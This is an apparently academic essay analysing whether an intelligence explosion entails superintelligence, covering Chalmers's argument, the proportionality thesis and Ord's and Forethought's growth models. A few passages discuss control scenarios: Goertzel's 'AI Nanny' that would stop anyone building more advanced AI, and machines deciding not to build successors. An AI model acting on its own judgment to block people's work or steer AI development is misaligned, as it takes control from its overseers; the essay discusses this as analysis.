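Aschenbrenner argues for that connection, but other people's descriptions of his work can leave the argument out. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* explains artificial superintelligence as "automated development of AI by AGI", which turns the supposed cause into a definition of the effect. Read literally, this definition means that superintelligence would arrive the day human-level AI took over AI development, even if every system it built were barely better than the last.

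### Popular explanations

Introductions to the subject tend to define an intelligence explosion by its outcome. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, describes AI creating smarter AI again and again, "all the way to superintelligence". It also warns that people have used "intelligence explosion" and related terms with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, likewise names superintelligence as the product of an explosion. The article then cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, in which 53 per cent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely. But the survey question was about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, because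 AI does most of the research and development, and it set no level for AI to reach. A quick reader could come away believing the survey found that about half of AI researchers think a rise to superintelligence is more likely than not.

### How the term changes meaning

Anyone who has picked up both kinds of definition can put together an argument like this:

1. AI is speeding up AI research.
2. That is an intelligence explosion.
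3. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence.
4. Therefore superintelligence is on its way.

There is good evidence for the first line. Chan and colleagues report, for instance, that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The second line already goes too far, because a speed-up is an explosion only if it feeds on itself strongly enough. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached that threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

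Suppose they reach it next year. The second line is then true if "intelligence explosion" means what Chan and colleagues mean by it, and the third is true if it means what Chalmers means by it. The argument fails because the two lines use the term in different senses.

Replacing the term with a definition makes the problem obvious. With Chan and colleagues' definition, the third line becomes "an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months is a rapid rise to superintelligence". That is a version of the conditional, and it is a claim about the world that needs evidence. With Chalmers's definition, the second line becomes "the speeding up of AI research is a rapid rise to superintelligence", which nobody could know without knowing how far the process will go. With either definition, the argument assumes the step it was supposed to establish.

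People seldom write out all four lines, which is partly why the mistake persists. One article reports the latest figures on automated coding and says that the intelligence explosion may have started. Another explains that an intelligence explosion ends in superintelligence. Both may be reasonable by their own definitions, but a reader who combines them makes the bad inference. Superintelligence may still be on its way, but this argument gives no reason to think so.

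### The same mistake in reverse

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If they define an intelligence explosion as a rise to superintelligence, and have good reasons to doubt that AI will get that far, they can reasonably conclude that there will be no intelligence explosion. They go wrong when they then take "no intelligence explosion" to mean that AI will not greatly speed up AI research.

Thorstad avoids this with a note in his paper that separates the hypothesis he rejects from various weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Readers may forget this distinction and remember only that a philosopher has argued against the intelligence explosion.

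Other critics also dispute the level AI would finally reach. Field and colleagues summarise the AI researcher François Chollet and others as arguing that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human comprehension and control. Even if no such systems emerge, AI research could still become dramatically faster for a time. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research, returns stayed at recent central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Even one year at that pace would have huge consequences for the companies and governments that had to deal with it, whatever level AI's abilities finally reached.

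Some reasons for doubting superintelligence also count against the speed-up. If each new idea in AI is much harder to find than the last, research may never accelerate for long. Other reasons have little to do with speed. For example, AI might lack the training data to become good at certain kinds of work outside AI research, and still improve very quickly at everything else. A sceptic who wants to reject both the speed-up and superintelligence has to check whether each reason counts against one or both.

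Thorstad's example of growth that did not last shows why this matters. The world's population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model was wrong about where the growth would lead, but the population was still growing unusually fast in 1960, and a critic could not have refuted that by pointing out that an infinite population is impossible.

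## Chalmers's argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rise to superintelligence, but he also gives reasons to expect one. His 2010 article sets them out as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

### Three premises and a proviso

In Chalmers's vocabulary, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is superintelligence. His premises are:

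1. Equivalence: people will build AI within centuries.
2. Extension: AI+ will follow within decades of the first AI.
3. Amplification: AI++ will follow within decades of the first AI+.

Together they imply that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, give or take. Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, governments might forbid the research, or the machines might not want successors.

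Not everything that blocks superintelligence counts as a defeater. For example, if AI+ systems tried to design better ones and couldn't, the amplification premise would be false. If every obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is almost trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that only creatures on planets where intelligence evolved can ask how hard it was to evolve, so evolution's success on Earth is weak evidence that the task is easy. In his reply to critics, Chalmers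 gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Whether an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence hardly depends on either argument, because an intelligence explosion already involves AI that can help to build AI.

The case for extension is that people will probably create AI by a method they can easily improve. Machine learning is more promising in this respect than human reproduction or brain simulation, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Human reproduction is currently the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but doing it more skilfully doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent.

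*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh's complaint that believers in a singularity mistake the intelligence to do a task for the ability to improve that intelligence. But the passage from Chalmers that Walsh gives as an example of this mistake is about extension, where human researchers make the improvements. His objection is stronger against amplification, where the machines have to make them.

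The deadlines matter too. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is rising anyway, with IQ scores going up by about three points a decade and culture still developing. Chalmers replied that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like superintelligence.

### From each machine to the next

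Chalmers's argument from self-improvement to superintelligence depends on the amplification premise. He supports the premise with an induction, which proves a claim for every case in an endless series by showing that it holds for the first case and that whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next.

Call the first AI+ system AI₁, and call its creator AI₀, which could be a person or a machine. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). Each later machine in the series is the work of the one before and exceeds it by at least δ. The induction then has three steps:

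1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever some machine AIₙ in the series exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it eventually includes a superintelligence.

The first step is true by definition. The second is the main substantive step, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

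Suppose AI₀ scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and creates AI₁, which scores 110. The best machine AI₀ can design therefore scores at least 110. AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₀, so according to the thesis, the best machine AI₁ can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best AI₀ can design. It therefore scores at least 121. That machine can design one that scores at least 133.1, and so on.

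Without the thesis, AI₁ might still be a better designer than AI₀, but we wouldn't know by how much. AI₁'s best design might score 110.1, and the next machine's best 110.11. If the gains kept shrinking like this, the machines could improve forever without reaching 111. The thesis rules out such shrinking gains.

Steps of constant proportion add up quickly. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the number of generations needed for a hundredfold gain is

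log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so the 49th generation passes the mark. With gains of 1 per cent it would take 463 generations, and if each machine were twice as good as the last it would take seven. The calendar time depends on how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations would last about half a century at one a year, or just over four years at one a month. Chalmers expects AI+ systems to run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so that each step takes much less time than the step from humans to AI+.

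Chalmers allows the thesis to apply only to one kind of AI system, one size of step and a limited number of generations, such as 100. Gains of about 4.7 per cent per generation would be enough for a hundredfold increase over 100 generations.

### How well supported is the thesis?

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain even larger. As an example, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

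Thorstad argues that this example cannot support the thesis. It comes from a single moment, the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even people who doubt there will be an explosion can agree that returns were high then. The example provides no evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. It also equates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed what he did. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything themselves.

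These criticisms seem right, and they leave little evidence for or against the thesis. Thorstad adds that studies of how AI models improve with more data, computing power and size have also found less than proportionate gains. But those studies are only indirect evidence about the thesis, because they relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it, while the thesis relates a machine's intelligence to its designer's.

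Chalmers said he had no knockdown argument. A journal published 26 responses to his article, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on proportionality, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Scales and endless steps

Even if the thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it can be false on another that ranks every machine in the same order. If we replace the scores of 100, 110 and 121 with their base-10 logarithms, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The first gain shrinks from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and by the 49th generation the gains are about 1 per cent. A hundredfold gain on the new scale, from 2 to 200, would take nearly 4,800 generations.

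Chalmers considers only scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. His argument therefore needs a single scale on which each generation's gain is proportionate and a hundredfold gain amounts to what people would call far greater than human intelligence.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. For example, someone could invent a scale on which every generation gains 10 per cent by definition. That would guarantee proportionality, but a machine that scored 10,000 might be only slightly better than a good engineer. The argument needs one scale that meets both requirements, and Chalmers doesn't identify one.

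Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if growth without limit on either implies growth without limit on the other. A score and its logarithm are similar, but a score and the percentage of correct answers in an exam are not, because the percentage can't exceed 100.

Chalmers also considers whether endless steps of the same size might fail to reach superintelligence. On an ordinary number line, equal steps eventually pass any level. Steps of 10 points, for example, take a machine from 100 to 10,000 in 990 generations. But Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that this property of numbers doesn't carry over to intelligence. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing other agents. Each is significantly more intelligent than the last, but the master deliberately keeps them all less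 intelligent than itself.

Alexander therefore measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after every counting number, so adding one repeatedly never reaches it. If superintelligence were at ω, each machine in an endless line could be significantly more intelligent than the last without any of them being superintelligent.

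Chalmers excludes this possibility by making δ a ratio and setting superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The conclusion then follows arithmetically, but this assumes that superintelligence is more of what people already have, in an amount that repeated improvement can reach.

### Can a machine design its superior?

Alexander also uses his ordinals to argue against the second step of the induction. He considers idealised agents that deduce facts in isolation forever, and ranks them by the ordinals they can identify. He proves that if one agent knows another's code, and knows that all the other's beliefs are true, the first must rank higher, because it can work out an ordinal larger than any the other can identify.

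A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and tries to make the new machine's beliefs true. On this measure, that makes the designer more intelligent than its design, so an explosion can't begin. The argument doesn't apply if two machines each write half the code and keep their half secret, because neither knows the whole. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares this to a biological principle that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation.

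The theorem doesn't rule out real machines designing better ones, because real machines have limited time. With unlimited time, a programmer could work out on paper every move her chess engine would make, but in an actual game she has only a couple of hours and loses to it. An intelligence explosion depends on what machines can do in hours or years.

In another argument from the theory of computation, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord claimed that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human brains do nothing that a computer couldn't, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fit within the limits of ordinary computation, and nothing suggests that Einstein was close to those limits.

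### The argument without "intelligence"

In the version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence", Chalmers uses two abilities, G and H. G is an ability, such as programming, that a system can use to build systems with more of it. H is an ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. The positive numbers G(a) and H(a) measure these abilities in a system a.

The argument depends on how closely H follows G, and Chalmers distinguishes two ways in which one ability can track another:

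- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). In other words, a system with twice as much G has at least twice as much H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level y, there is a level x such that every system with G(a) > x has H(a) > y. In other words, enough G guarantees any amount of H, although a small gain in H may require an enormous gain in G.

Chalmers also defines G′(a) as the highest level of G that a system a could give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from a, if two conditions hold. First, the system a must be able to create one with more G than it has, so G′(a) > G(a). Second, G must strictly track G′ in all the systems that descend from a through a series in which each system has more G than its creator. This second condition applies the proportionality thesis to a specific ability.

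The proof repeats the earlier reasoning. Let AI₀ be humanity, and suppose people can create AI₁, which has δ times as much G as they do. Then

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

The first inequality is true because G strictly tracks G′. The second is true because people created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create a system with at least δ times its own G, and each of its successors can do the same. If there are no defeaters, G passes every level. If G also loosely tracks H, then H passes every level too.

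### How G can explode alone

The first half of that proof does not use H. If programming ability is self-amplifying, it will explode whether or not anything else improves. The following table shows how three invented abilities change as G rises by 10 per cent in each generation. They all start at 100. The first always equals G, the second is 50 × log₁₀ G, and the third is 200G/(G + 100), which can never reach 200.

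| Generation | G | Strictly tracked ability | Loosely tracked ability | Untracked ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 259 | 121 | 144 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 10,672 | 201 | 198 |
| 97 | About 1 million | About 1 million | 301 | Just under 200 |

The untracked ability improves in every generation but never doubles, however far G rises. For the first few dozen generations it is ahead of the loosely tracked ability, so someone who watched only those generations might conclude that it was exploding along with G.

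Loose tracking may not be much use either. In Chalmers's fairly mild example, a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. With G rising 10 per cent per generation, that would take 73 generations instead of 49. The loosely tracked ability in the table would need nearly 4,800 generations for a hundredfold gain, or about 92 years at one generation a week, and G would have to reach a 1 followed by 200 zeros. H is mathematically certain to reach that hundredfold gain eventually, but the gain is very probably not guaranteed to be physically possible.

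Superintelligence requires an AI system to far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, so G would have to track ability across that range, including law, physics, negotiation and teaching. A few exceptions wouldn't matter, but if G tracked only programming and mathematics, even an unlimited explosion in G would leave AI short of superintelligence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* treats both halves of the argument as open problems: whether gains in the ability to improve AI compound from one generation to the next, and whether advances in AI research lead to broader ability.

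### Building what you cannot do

If G doesn't track H, Chalmers argues that it is enough for G to track H′, the ability to create systems that have H. In his example, a better designer is not especially likely to be happier, but it is somewhat more likely to be able to design happy systems. Each generation could then build a better designer to continue the main line, and build happy systems as offshoots.

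This makes the argument much stronger, because people already build machines that can do things their builders can't. Deep Blue's engineers could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Similarly, a line of AI systems that was excellent at AI research but very bad at diplomacy might still produce a system that is excellent at diplomacy.

But the designers have to be able to recognise success. Deep Blue's engineers could count wins, whereas someone who wants to build a wise judge has a less clear measure, and getting better at programming doesn't necessarily help her recognise wisdom. The designers also have to choose to build the offshoots. A programmer surrounded by specialist machines isn't itself superintelligent, although the whole collection might be if it counts as one system.

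Chalmers also allows the tracking to hold within only one type of AI system, as long as systems of that type can keep producing more of their own kind. G and H can amplify each other, so neither has to be self-amplifying alone. For example, better programming might allow machines to run more experiments, and better scientific judgement might help them choose which experiments to run.

### Three kinds of obstacle

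Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". The explosion therefore faces three kinds of obstacle.

Chalmers considers structural obstacles that could prevent self-amplification. Minds much more intelligent than people might be impossible, people might be unable to build them, or the gains might diminish from one generation to the next. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. He also considers whether AI could get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely, because there are so many ways to change a mind, and because designers can spot a better, very different design and switch to it directly.

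If there are correlation obstacles, one of AI's abilities explodes but few others improve with it. Chalmers calls the extent of correlation an open question, but suspects there will be enough to make any explosion interesting. This is a much weaker claim than saying there will be enough for superintelligence, since an explosion in programming and physics alone would be extremely interesting.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, cases in which the machines could create better successors but something stops them or they choose not to. Chalmers was inclined to consider these the most serious of the three kinds of obstacle.

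### Deciding not to build a successor

A defeater could make it false that an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence. Suppose AI+ systems make AI research twenty times as fast, and governments then shut down the largest data centres before anyone builds a superintelligence. That would be an intelligence explosion without superintelligence. It would still be consistent with Chalmers's conclusion, because he claims only that superintelligence will come absent defeaters. To forecast superintelligence from an explosion, one also has to show that defeaters are unlikely once the explosion has begun.

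Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, such as energy. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and such systems would probably find more. He admits that a shortage could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machines never had the ability to build successors, and says the difference hardly matters for his purposes. It makes no difference to the conditional, because an explosion that ran out of computer chips at the level of AI+ would count against it either way.

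The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if superintelligence is likely, we probably live in a simulation created by superintelligent beings, who will destroy us before we become a threat to them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, so most simulated civilisations would pose little danger to their creators and have little to fear from them.

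Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. People may not want to build more intelligent machines, or may stop one another from doing so. AI+ systems may not want to build them either, because of how people designed them or because they realise that a more intelligent successor would not be in their interests. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ system that strongly wants to build a better one may be enough if it is the first AI+. If others already exist, they may be able to stop it.

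Whether governments would intervene is uncertain. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States wouldn't prevent the creation of AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. But according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many decision-makers already consider AI self-improvement a red line. Ord mentions several possible restrictions, including a monthly limit on increases in AI's capabilities and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly limit would only delay superintelligence, but a permanent pause would prevent it.

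The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would prevent anyone from building more advanced AI until people understand the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but pointed out that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence, so someone would probably build a more intelligent ordinary system first. A working nanny could hold AI at a level well above human intelligence but below superintelligence for as long as it stayed in control.

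### The superteacher

After a talk that Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested applying Good's reasoning to her own profession. If we trained a superteacher, who was better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching. Those teachers could train better ones still. A "teaching explosion" would follow, and education would become far better than it is today.

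Hardly anyone expects this to happen, but the argument has the same form as Good's. If the form alone were enough to establish an explosion, we should expect both.

Chalmers suggests that the parody goes wrong at the extension premise, because improving ordinary teacher training might never produce a superteacher. Proportionality also looks doubtful. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching than the colleague's pupils. Even if she did, the capacity of the human brain would probably lead to diminishing returns before long.

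The last difference is probably the most important. A teacher has to work with the brains her pupils already have, but an AI system that designs another can change the learner itself, for instance by giving it more memory, a different structure or a better way of learning. It can also copy a successful result exactly, whereas each new teacher has to start from the beginning.

These are good reasons to expect machine design to go further than teaching, but they don't establish how much further. Changing the learner removes the limit that human brains impose. Machines may have limits of their own, and Good's argument doesn't show that those limits are above the level of superintelligence.

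## How self-improvement could speed up and still stop short

AI could improve faster with every round of self-improvement and still never rise far above its starting level. Its speed of improvement depends on the size of each gain and how long it takes, but how far it rises depends only on the total of the gains. If each gain is smaller than the last but the time per round shrinks even faster, improvement speeds up while the total gain can stay small.

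### Sixteen months of acceleration

As an example of diminishing returns, Chalmers describes a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after. Suppose the first system scores 100 on some scale and the gains keep halving. The score approaches

100 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 121.4

and no number of rounds can take it any higher.

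Chalmers doesn't specify how long each generation takes in his example. Suppose the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes a quarter as long as the one before because faster AI systems are doing the work. The whole series then takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 years, or 16 months.

| Round | Length | Gain | Growth rate per year, without compounding | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
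| 1 | 12 months | 10% | 10% | 110.0 |
| 2 | 3 months | 5% | 20% | 115.5 |
| 3 | 23 days | 2.5% | 40% | 118.4 |
| 4 | 6 days | 1.25% | 80% | 119.9 |
| 5 | 34 hours | 0.625% | 160% | 120.6 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 0.02% | 5,120% | 121.3 |

The gain halves with each round, but the time a round takes falls by three-quarters, so the growth rate doubles. Over the first five rounds, the rate rises sixteenfold, entirely because AI is improving AI. This is an intelligence explosion if the term means only self-reinforcing acceleration, but the AI ends about 21 per cent above where it began.

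Real rounds could hardly keep getting shorter like this. If every round took at least a day, the growth rate would peak in the fifth round and then fall, but the score would still approach 121.4.

Whether 21 per cent is a lot depends on the scale. A chess player who raised her rating of 2,800 by that much would reach about 3,400, and the odds of her beating her former self would be about 31 to one. A limited rise can therefore be large, but we can't tell from the acceleration how large it will be.

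### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar point against Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes such a series. He stipulates that every machine exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ, so the gains can't shrink towards zero. If real gains did shrink towards zero, the argument would still be valid, but its premise that each machine will create a significantly better one would be false.

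This is a good defence of the argument's logic, but it doesn't support the claim that an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence. The steps in a self-reinforcing acceleration can be arbitrarily small, so anyone who wants to infer superintelligence from the acceleration has to show separately that the gains won't fade.

McDermott also doubted the premise itself, arguing that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, which requires only a small extension. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

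McDermott and Chalmers agree more than this exchange suggests. McDermott accepts that AI could surpass people, and he would be surprised if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers doubts that the minimum and maximum are even close, so their remaining disagreement is about how far the limit is above human intelligence.

A system's score can also rise without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. If the system gains 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, its score eventually passes every level, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to gain 10 points and about 10^43 to gain 100. If the gains are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total never reaches 1.65 points. McDermott's objection therefore holds only if gains shrink quickly enough, and measuring a few rounds of real AI research might not show whether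 they do.

### Faster than exponential

Toby Ord's study for Forethought, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which came out in August 2026, sorts the most explosive possibilities into three classes:

- **Exponential growth** has a constant percentage rate. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially.
- **Super-exponential growth** eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate rises past every fixed level.
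- **Singular growth** is super-exponential growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date.

All three assume that ability can rise without limit, so none of them describes the sixteen-month example, where the score stays finite even as its growth rate rises without limit.

In the common equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth in capability that is faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He considers a slightly different one:

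dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite.

To find out whether an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) has such a date, Ord adds up the time that each small increase takes. An increase of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to rise from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

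t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at rate f(A), the total time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. If this total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time. The total is 1 for f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, and infinite for f(A) = A log A.

The difference matters when interpreting measurements of AI progress. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would multiply by about 1,300 in the first year but remain finite at every date, so a rising growth rate does not by itself show that a measure is heading for infinity.

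### How long each round takes

These equations treat feedback as continuous, but real feedback occurs in rounds. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI research, a round could take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most models neglect it.

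With a minimum generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't be singular, however enormous the gains are. Ord proves that singular growth requires two conditions:

1. The rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
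2. The gains add up without bound.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains are enormous, but the rounds shorten slightly too slowly for a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, a singularity occurs even if each round adds only 1/n to A. The sixteen-month example meets the first condition but fails the second.

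The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of such a process in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers adds the assumption that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so intelligence becomes infinite too. But if the 10 per cent gain halved with each generation, the machines would still become infinitely fast in four years, while their intelligence would rise by only 21.4 per cent in total.

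Nobody expects infinite speed in practice. Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time that each new generation of AI takes to develop. It can take decades to develop a new way of printing computer chips and months to improve pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a model that improved only those tools would probably run out of improvements soon.

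If there is a floor, models in which AI passes every level of capability by a certain date are wrong about the later part of an explosion. AI could still become superintelligent, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite capability, and ordinary exponential growth would reach any given level if it continued for long enough. But a floor does remove an easy argument for superintelligence, that the curve becomes vertical and therefore has to cross any threshold.

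### Where the rise could stop

Ord lists several ceilings that AI could run into, starting with the most distant:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game and would find some chaotic systems impossible to predict.
- **Resources.** The best possible algorithms and hardware would still have to make do with one star's energy for a long time.
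- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much worse use of computing power than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Data on many subjects is scarce, especially where knowledge is hard to put into words, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills.
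- **The starting system.** Limitations of the first AI could stall progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Ord points out that people discussing self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume it would continue until it reached the first of these ceilings. The first two are so remote that they give little reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence. But the last three are not guaranteed to be far above human ability. These three also depend on how people build the first systems, so two explosions that begin with the same acceleration could end at very different levels.

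Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites some evidence that algorithms can stop improving. An analysis of many families of computer algorithms, not just those for AI, found that close to half had become barely more efficient on very large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI has been much closer to the second group so far. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months.

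Ord combines the floor on generation time with a ceiling on ability to describe an explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability nears its ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

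A standard equation for the last two phases is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

in which K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, the second term slows growth by only 1 per cent. At half of K it slows growth by half, and at K growth stops. Measurements from early in the process would therefore fit almost any high value of K about equally well.

Ord puts the plateau at "some high level", but his model doesn't specify how high, or where superintelligence would be on the same scale. He warns that we can't tell from growth over a limited period whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Predicting where the explosion would end is even harder.

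### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Progress can become harder without ever becoming impossible. The economist Charles Jones described two reasons why research yields diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. And researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Jones's equation includes both effects:

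dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, λ is at most 1 and represents the duplication, and β is greater than zero and represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential, though it never stops. If AI does the research, better AI means more labour. For a fixed amount of computing power, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

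dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

with a different constant k. If λ is greater than β, the extra labour more than makes up for the harder ideas, and growth is faster than exponential. If λ is smaller, growth never keeps up with an exponential, but it still has no ceiling. As Ord notes, that is a product of the simple formula, and more flexible equations can easily produce a limit.

Diminishing returns count against the claim that an intelligence explosion entails superintelligence only if they worsen after the acceleration has begun and end it before AI becomes superintelligent. The same is true of a shortage of computing power.

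### An estimate of the room for improvement

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how long such an acceleration would last. Their model starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Better software then provides more research labour, which improves the software further. The model assumes that computing power stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

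Three quantities largely determine the result:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves at first | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude of efficiency left | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers and partly from simple economic models. Returns measure how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If returns are above 1, progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, and if they are below 1, it slows. The third quantity is the distance to what Davidson and Houlden call the effective limits of software.

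They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI progressed more in one year than it would in three years at the recent pace. In about 20 per cent, it progressed more than it would in ten years at that pace. They think progress averaged over a year could be ten times as fast as before, but not thirty times as fast unless AI research finds a radically different approach.

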